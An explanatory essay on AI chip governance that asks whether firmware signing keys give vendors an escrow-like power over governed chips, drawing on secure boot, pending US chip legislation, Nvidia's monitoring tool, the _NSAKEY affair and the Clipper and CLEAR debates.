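# Firmware signing keys as a form of exceptional access to governed AI chips

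## How chips accept firmware, and what exceptional access means

Firmware is low-level software, stored with a chip, that starts the chip and controls its functions. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, ships those processors with firmware and keeps releasing new versions to fix faults and close security holes. Nvidia digitally signs the important parts of each version with a secret key, and the processor runs those parts only if the signature passes a check. Makers of phones, laptops and network equipment do much the same.

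Some researchers and legislators want AI chips to enforce governance rules. A chip might report which country it is in, stop after a set amount of computing, or start only with a valid licence. If these rules are in firmware, anyone who can get new firmware signed can loosen, tighten or remove them. Some people compare that power to the key escrow schemes of the 1990s, in which government agencies held keys to encrypted telephone calls. Others see it as an ordinary risk that every maker of signed software already faces. Much of the disagreement depends on how a chip accepts firmware.

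### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash serves as the file's fingerprint.

A digital signature ties that fingerprint to a key. The signer has two linked keys, one secret and one public. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers $N$ and $e$, and the secret key is a number $d$. The signer takes the hash $h$ (padded to a standard length) and computes $s = h^d \bmod N$. Anyone with the public key can check that $s^e \bmod N$ gives back $h$. Working out $d$ from the public key requires factoring $N$, which nobody can do at the sizes in use. Many newer chips use elliptic-curve signatures, which rely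 on different arithmetic but still use a secret key to sign and a public key to check.

A valid signature shows that someone who could use the secret key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show what the file does.

### Secure boot

Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which the chip checks each piece of firmware for a valid signature before running it. Designs differ in detail, but a typical one goes like this:

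1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program, the boot code, which the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory at the factory. No update can alter it.
2. The boot code loads a firmware image from rewritable memory on the circuit board, along with the image's signature and the signer's public key.
3. It hashes that public key and compares the result with a value that the manufacturer burned into the chip's fuses, tiny links that an electric current changes permanently. A different key gives a different hash, and the process ends there.
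4. It hashes the firmware image and checks the signature against the public key.
5. It compares the image's version number with a counter, also in fuses, that holds the lowest version the chip may load.
6. If everything matches, the firmware starts and checks the next piece of software in the same way. If anything fails, the chip halts, or tries a spare copy that has to pass the same tests.

The boot code and the fused key are the root of trust: every later check rests on them, and nothing checks them in turn.

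The fifth step is rollback protection. Without it, an attacker could load a genuine old version of the firmware that has a known security hole, because its signature is still valid. With rollback protection, the vendor can have a new version burn another fuse, which raises the minimum version the chip will accept. Burning a fuse is permanent, so the chip will never again accept the older versions. The vendor has to remember to raise the minimum, the number of fuses limits how often it can do so, and a customer who finds that the new version breaks something cannot go back. On a governed chip, the same mechanism would stop an owner from reloading firmware that predates a rule, but it would not make an owner install the new version in the first place.

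Many chips also support attestation, in which the chip hashes the firmware it is running and signs the hash so that a remote computer can confirm which chip it is and what it is running. Each chip signs with its own identity key, which is stored on the chip and is separate from the firmware signing key used for secure boot. The vendor keeps the firmware signing key on its own premises and uses it for millions of chips. Someone who extracts an identity key can impersonate one chip, whereas someone who can use the firmware signing key can change what all of them run.

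### Where the signing keys are

A thief with a copy of a signing key could sign firmware at any time, on a computer the vendor never sees, and every chip with the matching public key would accept it. Vendors therefore keep their important keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that make signatures without releasing the key. A build server sends the module the hash of a new firmware image, and the module checks that the request comes from an account with permission, then returns a signature. Vendors can set a module to require smart cards from several employees before it will work, and many modules erase their keys if someone opens the case.

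Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module makes it very hard to steal. But the module receives only a hash of the firmware, typically 32 or 48 bytes, and some credentials, so it cannot evaluate the firmware itself. An intruder who controls an approved account can therefore have malicious firmware signed without ever touching the key. This makes it more useful to ask who has signing authority, the ability to get a valid signature made, than who holds the key. At a large vendor, the people with signing authority may include release managers, administrators of the build system and anyone who has broken into that system.

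Vendors also tend to use more than one key. The root key, whose fingerprint is in the fuses, stays offline. Staff bring it out rarely, to sign a short certificate stating that a second key, the working key, may sign firmware for a given product. The working key then signs the routine releases. During secure boot, the chip checks the root key against the fuses, uses the root key to verify the certificate, and uses the working key to verify the firmware.

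The extra link exists so that the vendor can recover if a working key leaks. The vendor can certify a new key and ship an update that burns a fuse to revoke the old one. A leaked root key has no equivalent remedy, because its fingerprint is in the silicon of every chip already sold. Some designs leave room for spare root keys, each of which can replace one leaked key.

### The Clipper chip

Exceptional access is a deliberate way for a third party, usually a government, to get past a system's protection. Key escrow is one form, in which an agent holds a copy of a decryption key and can release it. The standard example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting police listen with legal authority.

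Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key, called the unit key. When the chip was programmed, the government split this key into two 80-bit components. Combining them gave the unit key, but either one alone gave no information about it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to hold one set of components, and an office of the Treasury Department was to hold the other.

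For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key. The chip encrypted the conversation with this key and also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the session key, encrypted with the unit key, along with the chip's serial number and a short checksum. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a key common to all Clipper chips. Police with a wiretap order could use the common key to decrypt the field and read the serial number. They then had to get the two components of the unit key from the two escrow agents, so that they could rebuild it, recover the session key and listen to the call.

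The agents could release or withhold their key components. Neither agent could decrypt anything alone, but the two together could decrypt any recorded call the telephone had ever made or would make, because the unit key never changed. They could not alter how the chip worked or switch it off.

Few people outside government bought Clipper telephones, because buyers could get encryption without escrow elsewhere and had little reason to trust a secret government algorithm. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the escrow by sending a bogus access field. The field's checksum had only 16 bits, so a computer could find a passing value by trial and error.

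### Why rules for AI chips may end up in firmware

The immediate reason for wanting rules in AI chips is smuggling. American export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced processors to China, but large numbers arrive there anyway. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from September 2025, cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth had reached China within three months. Chips typically go legally to a company in a third country such as Malaysia, which relabels them, ships them on and disappears.

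The best-known technical answer is a location check based on delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with its identity, signed with the key it holds. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip can be no further away than $d = ct/2$. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Slow networks can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a chip in a permitted location may fail the test if its connection is bad. A smuggled chip can seem closer than it is only if someone has extracted its identity key and put it in a machine nearer the server.

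Much of what location verification needs is already in the hardware. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that modern GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of processor most AI runs on) can already prove their identity cryptographically, and developers have demonstrated a location check on Nvidia's H100. His colleagues estimate that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months, whereas a major change to a chip's architecture usually takes two to three years. They also estimate a need for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These estimates come from a group that works on compute governance, and the industry disputes their premise. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs,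 called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who backs the legislation, says Nvidia's own people privately disagreed with that assessment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The account is Foster's recollection, though it is consistent with what the chips can already do.

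Firmware has advantages beyond cost. A location check only requires the chip to respond to a server, which judges the response, while a compute limit or licence requirement has to stop or slow the chip whatever software the owner runs. The code that enforces such a rule must therefore run beneath the owner's software, in either fixed hardware or firmware. Fixed hardware can't be changed during the chip's life, and policy on AI chips changes faster than that. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Trump administration had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese customers case by case, that Nvidia has since stopped selling it there, and that a pending bill would bar chips one generation newer for at least 18 months. A government that expects to revise its thresholds will want them in firmware, which can be updated.

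Vendors can also update the firmware on chips that customers already own, but a signed update has no effect until it is installed. A smuggler has no motive to install one that reports his location. A vendor can push owners to update by making new driver software require the new firmware, or regulators could require permissions that expire.

### What exists and what is proposed

As of early December 2026, no US law requires AI chips to carry a governance rule in firmware. Nvidia's monitoring tool is in use, Congress is close to passing a bill on location checks, and Foster has announced but not yet introduced a bill on licences.

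Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill on location, in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members followed on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. That text leaves the method open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and periodic audits at the buyer's site count as one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects that announcing inspections in advance gives a smuggler time to move things. For firmware, it matters more that the Commerce Department would choose the method and could pick one that requires no change to the chip.

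There is some reason to think the department would prefer the signal-based check. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the methods and found this one the cheapest, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also considered it the hardest to evade. Under the committee's text, the department would have up to a year from enactment to impose a requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

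The Chip Security Act does not give anyone the power to disable a chip. Infobae notes that if a processor turned up in the wrong country, the authorities would know where it was but could not switch it off. Chipmakers would have to notify the government of suspected diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Commerce Department would also study further safeguards. That study is the provision most likely to lead to stronger rules later.

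In early December the bill came close to becoming law. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the final text of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips. Those people expected the text within days. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which still seems to leave room for compliance without firmware.

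Foster's own plans go further than the Act. Before it reached the House, he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write two sets of rules, one to track chips and another to prevent chips without a proper licence from booting. Only the first went into the Act. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and, in Newsroom America's wording, would have to verify it before they could connect. The difference between booting and connecting matters because a chip that will not boot without a licence needs the check in its own firmware, while a cloud service or network operator could refuse a connection from outside the chip. The difference may come from press paraphrase, and the bill has no published text to settle it. Foster has also not publicly settled who would issue the licences or whose key would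 sign them. Of the measures before Congress or promised to it, this one would most clearly make a chip's ability to run depend on a signature.

The monitoring tool is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. It began as an optional service for data centre operators to monitor temperatures, power use and faults across their machines. On 30 November 2026, shortly before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the aim is to verify which chips those companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customer sites after delivery.

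The tool already exists, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, but the company has so far only announced the requirement to use it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it will establish location in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for operators who don't comply. The requirement is also a condition Nvidia sets for its own customers, so Nvidia could withdraw it, and it does not bind other chipmakers as a statute would.

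Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that the operator installs on the server that hosts the GPUs, and it does not enforce anything in firmware. Nvidia, which denies that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors, says the program can read data from the GPUs but cannot change their settings. An operator who removed the program would end this monitoring, which an auditor might well notice, but the GPUs would keep computing.

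Nvidia's monitoring program relies on firmware for its evidence. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, the program asks each GPU for measurements of its state, and the GPU signs them with credentials that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This works on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, can join the monitoring service without the cryptographic check. A GPU passes if its firmware matches a version that Nvidia built and listed, whatever that version does, so an auditor who relies on the result also relies on Nvidia to control its own releases.

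## The case that a firmware signing key works like an escrowed key

Nvidia's monitoring program only reports on chips. The comparison between signing keys and key escrow concerns firmware that also restricts what chips can do. In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

1. The governance rule is in firmware, and an update can replace that firmware.
2. The chip runs any firmware that has a valid signature and a recent enough version number, whatever the firmware does.
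3. The owner cannot produce a valid signature, so the owner cannot write firmware that the chip will run.
4. Therefore anyone with signing authority can change the rule without the owner's agreement to what the new rule is.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can block the chip's work. The rules would deliberately be placed in the processor's firmware so that a signed update could change them. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work. The proposal leaves open who would set the rules, from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states, but concedes that whoever has that power "can also very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

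Requiring more signatures would not make the chip check what the firmware does. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), includes pseudocode for an update check that accepts an update once it has enough valid signatures from different signers, without examining the rules inside it. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security modules in cars, describes the same risk, in which an attacker who compromises the signing process can distribute "malicious but validly signed firmware" on a large scale.

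An owner may be able to refuse an update, and how much protection that gives depends on the design. But the owner can only choose between the vendor's old firmware and its new firmware.

Someone who can sign firmware for a governed chip could get past two protections. The chip's rule protects the public, or the government that wrote the rule, from the owner. The owner also has some protection from everyone else, because the rule is known and the chip otherwise does what the owner tells it to. A signer can lift the rule, which defeats the government's purpose, or tighten it, which takes away computing power that the owner paid for.

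### A chip with a compute cap

Suppose a chip performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and a rule allows it $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations in each 90-day period. (The figures are invented.) The firmware keeps a running count $n$ and starts a job of $w$ operations only if $n + w \le C$, where $C$ is the cap. At full speed, the chip reaches its cap after $4 \times 10^6$ seconds, or about 46 days, and then sits idle until the next period.

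To help one customer, the vendor writes a new firmware version that reads the chip's identity and drops the check if that identity is on a list. The signature is valid on every chip of that model, so anyone can copy the file and install it, but chips that are not on the list keep the old cap. A favoured customer with 10,000 chips can now do about $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations per period, up from $4 \times 10^{25}$.

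The same file can contain a second list, of chips whose cap falls to $4 \times 10^{20}$. Those chips reach their limit in under five days. Their owner would rather not install the file, so this works only if refusing has a worse consequence. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, firmware could expire unless the owner updates it regularly, for example every three months. The owner would then have to choose between less than five days of computing per period and none.

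They argue that a ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, which would make it hard for the rule-setters to single anybody out. That is true if somebody reads the code and finds no lists of particular targets in it. They want the whole design to be open source and auditable, so somebody could check. The chip itself would accept a ruleset with or without such lists.

To report how a chip is used, new firmware could record the size and start time of every job, sign the record with the chip's identity key and send it to a server. The firmware would also have to refuse new jobs until the server confirmed receipt, because the owner controls the network and can block the message.

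The signer also has power because it can withhold signatures. If the firmware has a security hole, the chip will reject even a correct fix from its owner unless the vendor signs it. Without a signed fix, the hole stays open for as long as the chip is in use. A vendor can easily withhold fixes from a whole model by ending support for it. Withholding a fix from one customer is harder, because a signed file that works on one chip works on all others of that model unless it contains a list of chip identities.

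Withholding an operating licence has a more direct effect. An owner can block a message that tells a chip to stop but cannot forge a licence that lets it continue, so Petrie and colleagues consider refusal to renew the only reliable remote off-switch. A firmware update that expires works the same way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another report in the series, considers a case in which several states must approve each update and every device locks down because they cannot agree on the next one.

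One fix is to let a single state's signature extend the life of the old firmware, but a state could then publicly approve a stricter update, secretly sign an extension of the old version, and keep running it in some of its own data centres. Attestation and rollback protection would help against this, but rollback protection does not work on a chip that never installed the stricter version.

### Comparison with an escrow agent

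The signer of the capped chip's firmware has several powers, whereas the two agencies that were to hold the Clipper chip's key components could only release them.

| Aim | Signer of the capped chip's firmware | Clipper escrow agents |
|---|---|---|
| Free one party from a restriction | Signs firmware that removes the cap on listed chips | No equivalent, because the telephone had no usage limit |
| Restrict one party | Signs firmware with a lower cap, which takes effect on installation | No equivalent |
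| Learn what a user does | Signs firmware that reports each job from then on | Release both components, so that police can decrypt any recorded call, past or future |
| Harm a user by refusing | Leaves a security hole open, or lets the chip's permission lapse | No equivalent, because refusal kept the calls private |

The last row matters most for the comparison. A user worried about escrow wanted the escrow agents to resist releasing keys, but the owner of a governed chip needs the signer to keep signing for the chip to stay safe or, under some designs, to run at all. The owner can therefore lose the use of the machine in a dispute with the signer, even if the signer never issues a hostile update.

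A signing key is weaker than an escrowed key in one respect, because it cannot recover a past job if the firmware kept no record of it. But it reaches more devices, since a firmware signature is valid on every chip that has the matching public key, while each pair of Clipper components opened only one telephone. A vendor can also sign alone, whereas Clipper needed two agencies to act together.

In both key escrow and firmware signing, someone other than the user controls a secret key, and the device cannot distinguish proper uses of that key from improper ones.

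Advocates of escrow have also pointed to the resemblance between signing keys and escrowed keys. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former top Microsoft engineer, proposed that phone makers keep a key that could recover a seized phone's passcode when police have a court order. He noted that the makers already guard signing keys. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described his proposal as update signing in reverse, but rejected the idea that the two keys are equally safe to keep, partly because misuse of a signing key is easier to detect.

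### Signed updates as a "ready-made" backdoor

The computer scientist Bryan Ford made the argument about signing keys in March 2016, while Apple was resisting an FBI demand that it write software to help open a dead attacker's iPhone. In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a post on Princeton University's Freedom to Tinker blog, he wrote that nearly all personal devices already had a "ready-made 'backdoor'" in the form of automatic updates that a digital signature validates.

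Ford described two ways a government could use a company's signing key. It could demand a copy, as the American government demanded the master keys of Lavabit, the encrypted email service Edward Snowden used. If a hardware security module stopped the company from copying the key out, the government could order the company to sign an altered version of the software and keep quiet about it. Ford thought the risk applied to any organisation that releases software, including open source, because very few users compile the source code themselves to check whether it matches the update they receive.

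He also connected this to the history of escrow, arguing that the government lost the public fight over Clipper and then went after encryption in less visible ways. His example was a standard random number generator in which the National Security Agency (NSA) had apparently hidden a backdoor that only the holder of a secret could use. An unknown attacker later found that generator in Juniper Networks routers, replaced the secret with their own and took over the backdoor.

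Ford's post is an argument that also promotes his own remedy, a scheme in which devices would accept only updates that many independent witnesses had seen. It does not document a case of secret signing. The mechanism he describes still applies to AI chips, where the signer has less to do. Changing the rule on a governed chip may be all the signer wants, whereas altering phone software is only a step towards reading someone's data.

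Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme reach a similar view through operating licences in *Resourced Authority* (August 2026). The paper presents a mathematical model in which the people an AI agent affects decide, period by period, whether it may keep running. Supporters and objectors each contribute a special currency. Each side's score is the sum of the square roots of its contributions, squared, so many modest contributions can outweigh one large one. In their example, five supporters who give 4 units each score $(5\sqrt{4})^2 = 100$. One objector who gives 36 units scores 36, despite giving more than the supporters' combined 20. The agent may therefore run, and the decision becomes a signed licence that states which model may run, when, and with how much compute. The chip halts when the licence expires or its budget runs out.

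The chip receives the licence and its signature but not the vote. The holder of the licence key could therefore let the agent run by signing after the supporters had lost, or stop it by refusing to sign after they had won. Chandra and colleagues write that whoever holds the key "is the governance authority" and that its custody is "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". They suggest that the custodian could be a group of stakeholders' representatives who sign jointly, a regulator, or an escrow agent.

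In this model, the licence key is different from the firmware signing key, and no licence can grant more compute than a ceiling that the chip enforces separately. Chandra and colleagues write that this ceiling holds "in silicon", but they assign its enforcement to the programmable layer that Petrie and colleagues designed, whose rules change through signed firmware updates. If the ceiling is in that firmware, the firmware signer can raise it. If the public key for checking licences is there too, the signer has more power over the chip than the licence key holder, because the signer can replace the public key so that the chip accepts licences from someone else.

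### Windows and the _NSAKEY

A signature check also enforced a government's rule during the encryption disputes of the 1990s, which included the one over Clipper. American law at the time restricted the export of strong encryption. Microsoft wanted to sell one version of Windows worldwide and let other companies add their own encryption modules. Under its 1993 design, Windows checked each module for a digital signature and would not run it without one. Microsoft held the signing keys and confirmed that a module's maker had export approval before signing the module for use abroad.

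Scott Culp of Microsoft's Security Response Center later explained that a signature meant only that the vendor's export paperwork was in order. Microsoft did not verify what the module did. A private company was therefore using its signing key to enforce an export control on software that customers had already bought and installed. This is the closest precedent for what some legislators now want from chipmakers.

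In September 1999 Andrew Fernandes, chief scientist of a Canadian security firm called Cryptonym, published his discovery that the Windows check accepted signatures from either of two keys. Microsoft had accidentally left programmers' labels in an update to Windows NT 4, and the second key was labelled _NSAKEY. Green announced the finding on the Cypherpunks mailing list and wrote that the holder of either key could install security services without the user's authorisation. According to *MS denies giving NSA key* (Bowman, 1999), Cryptonym claimed that Microsoft had included the key to give the American government access to users' computers.

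Microsoft (1999) denied it the same day, saying that the key belonged to Microsoft and that it had not shared the key with the NSA or anyone else. The company said the label referred to the NSA's role as technical reviewer for export controls, and that it had consistently opposed the government's key escrow proposals.

In April 2000, Duncan Campbell, who had written a report on communications surveillance for the European Parliament, pressed Culp for more detail. *Microsoft offer to resolve "questions about NSA_key"* (Campbell, 2000) reproduces the whole exchange. Culp told him that the second key was a backup in case a disaster, such as an earthquake in Seattle, destroyed the primary. The two private keys were in separate hardware devices in different places, because copying one device would have taken too long under a tight schedule. Microsoft had never signed a production module with the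 backup, and had renamed it KEY2 in autumn 1999. Culp declined to release the design documents, but said several governments had received them during security evaluations. Two days later he ended the correspondence, complaining that it was "spiraling into the realm of conspiracy theory".

Fernandes found it odd that Microsoft would keep a second key as a backup. In a comment that Young (2000) circulated in *Andrew Fernandes on NSA back doors*, he objected that Microsoft did not need one, because hardware signing devices almost always let their owner export the key in encrypted form, often split among several managers. If Microsoft lost both keys, it would have to patch every copy of Windows in the world. He also pointed out that the export regulations did not require a backup key.

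Accounts of the NSA's part in the design also conflicted. In *Microsoft, the NSA, and you*, Hettinga (1999) passed on an analysis by Russ Cooper, editor of the NTBugtraq security mailing list. Sources close to Microsoft had told Cooper that the NSA insisted on a backup key before the Commerce Department would approve the product. Culp told Campbell that the NSA had not told Microsoft how to build anything and had only reviewed a design that already contained the key.

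Nobody ever showed that the NSA held the private half of the second key. Linux Today's *NSA key to Windows* excerpted a CNN report in which Fernandes said the evidence pointed to the NSA's involvement but not to who owned the key. Cooper's grounds for suspicion include the key's name, the unexplained second key and a weakness it introduced, but no module signed by anyone outside Microsoft. Microsoft couldn't prove its innocence either. Cooper suggested that it sign something with the second key, but that would have shown only that Microsoft had the key, not that nobody else did. Culp made the same point from the company's side. If Microsoft had kept copies of a single key, he wrote, people could as easily have accused it of giving one to the NSA, and this was "true of any signing mechanism".

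Writing in *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) called the accusation implausible. He asked why the NSA would need its own key in Windows when it could persuade Microsoft to hand over the main one, or to sign a module that the agency had tampered with. He also doubted that conspirators would label a secret key with the agency's name. He allowed that the NSA might have wanted a key for its own computers, to install classified encryption without showing it to Microsoft. His reasoning clears the second key of most suspicion, but only because a government that can influence the ordinary signer needs no key of its own. For AI chips, the concern is therefore the vendor's own signing authority, which a search for hidden extra keys would miss.

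Fernandes showed that a user could overwrite the second key in Windows with one of their own, sign a module with it and run strong encryption that had no export approval, while Microsoft's own modules went on working under the first key. He concluded that export control was "effectively dead for Windows". The user could do this because the keys were in ordinary, editable software. It fails on a chip whose fuses contain the fingerprint of the root key, so chip owners have less chance than Windows users of escaping a bad rule.

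### How far the argument goes

The argument does not apply to a rule in fixed hardware, which no signature can change, and it weakens if the owner can install their own keys. Where neither exception applies, it shows only that someone with signing authority could rewrite the rules on every chip of a model. Makers of phones, cars and operating systems have had the same ability for years, and most customers have accepted it in exchange for security fixes.

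Evidence is needed to show whether anyone uses that ability against owners, or for favoured ones. In the _NSAKEY affair, the key's label was suggestive and the company stopped answering questions, but nobody found a misused signature. Proof of use would have to be something like a validly signed file that the vendor never released publicly, or a legal order requiring the vendor to make one.

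## The case that firmware signing keys are an ordinary risk

Phones, laptops, cars and routers all run code that the vendor can replace by signing a new version. People who regard firmware signing as an ordinary risk would add governed AI chips to that list. In their view, a chip owner, like any other customer, should ask whether the vendor guards its key well and fixes faults quickly.

### What customers get from a signing key

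All complex firmware contains mistakes, and attackers can exploit some of them, so a vendor needs a way to replace firmware on machines it has already sold. If a chip accepted unsigned firmware, anyone who broke into the server around it could install their own. If it accepted no updates, a flaw found a month after the sale would remain for the life of the chip. The Cato Institute opposed Ray Ozzie's plan for unlocking phones but accepted the risk of signing keys, because it judged that risk far smaller than the risk of leaving users without authenticated security fixes.

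Owners could instead sign their own firmware. That might suit a data centre with a strong security team, but it would also let owners remove the restrictions on a governed chip. Someone else therefore needs signing authority, and the vendor already has it.

A firmware rule also needs no new secret key. The Clipper chip needed an escrowed key for every telephone, but a compute cap can rely on the key that already signs an AI chip's firmware. Nvidia could sign firmware today that slowed or disabled every GPU that installed it, and customers still buy the GPUs. Adding a cap gives the signer little new power over an unwilling owner.

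But a cap makes the key worth more to a thief. Cato's analysts consider security adequate when breaching it costs more than the attacker can expect to gain. The invented chip from the previous section reaches its cap after 46 days and then sits idle for 44, so a customer with 10,000 of them loses about 10.5 million chip-hours in each 90-day period. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, firmware without the cap would be worth about $21 million per period to that customer. Precautions that were adequate before the rule may therefore no longer be adequate. A vendor can respond by spending more on security, as it would for any asset that had risen in value.

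### The dispute over CLEAR

In 2018 Ozzie's plan, which he called CLEAR, led to a public argument about how safe signing keys are. Steven Levy described the plan in a Wired article that Columbia Engineering reprinted. CLEAR applied only to phones that police already held. The vendor would generate a key pair, put the public key in every phone and keep the private key, called the access key, in a vault. Each phone would create its own extra PIN, encrypt it with the public key and store the result.

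Police with a court order would make the phone display the encrypted PIN and send it to the vendor. The vendor's staff would check the request, decrypt the PIN and send it back. Once police entered the PIN, the phone would unlock and permanently disable itself, so nobody could alter its contents or keep using it to spy on its owner.

Ozzie pointed out that the security of all mobile devices already depends on the keys that sign operating system updates, and that a compromise of them could put billions of users at risk. He argued that vendors who gave the access key the same protection would face no weakness they did not already manage. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner and former colleague of Ozzie's, called the approach "completely reasonable". Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, had made a similar suggestion, according to Techdirt's *White Paper Points Out Just How Irresponsible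 'Responsible Encryption' Is* (2018), which reports on a paper by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn.

Five security researchers, including Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, replied in Ars Technica (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018, *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*). They objected that vendors would use an access key thousands of times a year, and that nobody knew how to keep such a key secure. They also considered an access key far more valuable to most attackers than a signing key, because a thief could use it to open a phone immediately. A thief with a signing key would still have to write malicious software and get it onto the phone.

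In a set of slides titled *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal*, Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued that how often a key is used matters. He wrote that vendors use signing keys a few times a year and know in advance when they will need them, so they can add layers of protection. A vendor could require several senior employees to travel to the vault a few times a year, but not many times a day. Bellovin also asked how a vendor would protect a constantly used key against "routinization", presumably the tendency of staff to stop checking what they approve.

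Pfefferkorn argued that a few trusted people can handle the update key, but that vendors would have to hire more people to handle police requests to unlock devices, each of whom might leak, sell or misuse the key. The FBI alone claimed that it had failed to unlock about 7,800 devices in a year, and thousands of local police departments would add their own requests.

In *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie’s “Clear” Proposal* (Cryptography Engineering, 2018), Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green contrasted a signing key with an access key. A vendor uses the signing key about once a month and can revoke it if it turns up in the wrong hands. Staff might use the access key dozens of times a day, and a sophisticated thief could copy it without anyone ever finding out.

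Ozzie answered that companies already manage keys at scale, citing Apple's system for verifying thousands of app developers. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, an article on privacy and encryption law, reports two proposals for making an access key more like a signing key. Stefan Savage, who had designed a scheme similar to Ozzie's, suggested requiring several people to take part in each use and keeping auditable records. Another researcher, Varia, suggested answering police requests only as often as the vendor releases updates. Both suggestions imply that frequency of use matters, and Varia's would make police wait for weeks.

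Neither side wanted vendors to give up signing keys, and most participants treated them as fairly safe. Techdirt's *Software Legend Ray Ozzie Thinks He Can Safely Backdoor Encryption* attacks the plan but grants that companies like Apple keep their signing keys secret. But Green wrote that "signing keys leak all the time" and gave the example of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, which carried valid signatures made with keys presumably stolen from software vendors.

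Green's example is weaker for chips than for ordinary software. Windows accepted signatures from many companies, so an attacker could look for one that guarded its key badly, whereas a GPU accepts only its own vendor's firmware. But the critics' relative confidence in signing keys is also limited evidence. They were arguing against access keys, so the contrast helped their case, and they had no reason to look hard at the safer of the two. Their arguments support the claim that signing keys are easier to protect than access keys, but not that signing keys are safe enough to use for enforcing a government's rules.

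CLEAR also had a flaw that a criminal could exploit without stealing a key. When Ozzie presented the plan at Columbia in January 2018, the cryptographer Eran Tromer pointed out that a criminal could copy the encrypted PIN from a victim's phone and hack a second phone to display it. Police would seize the second phone and ask the vendor to unlock it. The vendor would decrypt the victim's PIN, and the hacked phone would pass it to the criminal. The attack would have worked because the vendor could not tell which phone a request came from. Bellovin notes that an earlier group of experts, himself included, had missed this flaw.

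### How the two kinds of key differ

The table compares an update-signing key with the access key in CLEAR, mainly as the critics described them.

| | Signing key | Access key |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | From a few times a year to about once a month | Many times a day |
| Reach into past data | None directly, though malicious software can read whatever is still on the device | Everything stored on a seized phone |
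| Evidence left behind | A signed file on the target's device | None from the decryption itself, though CLEAR would disable the phone |
| Number of people with access | A few trusted employees | A larger staff, to answer requests from many police forces |
| Who notices misuse | The owner, or a security researcher who finds the file | Possibly nobody, unless the owner finds the phone disabled |

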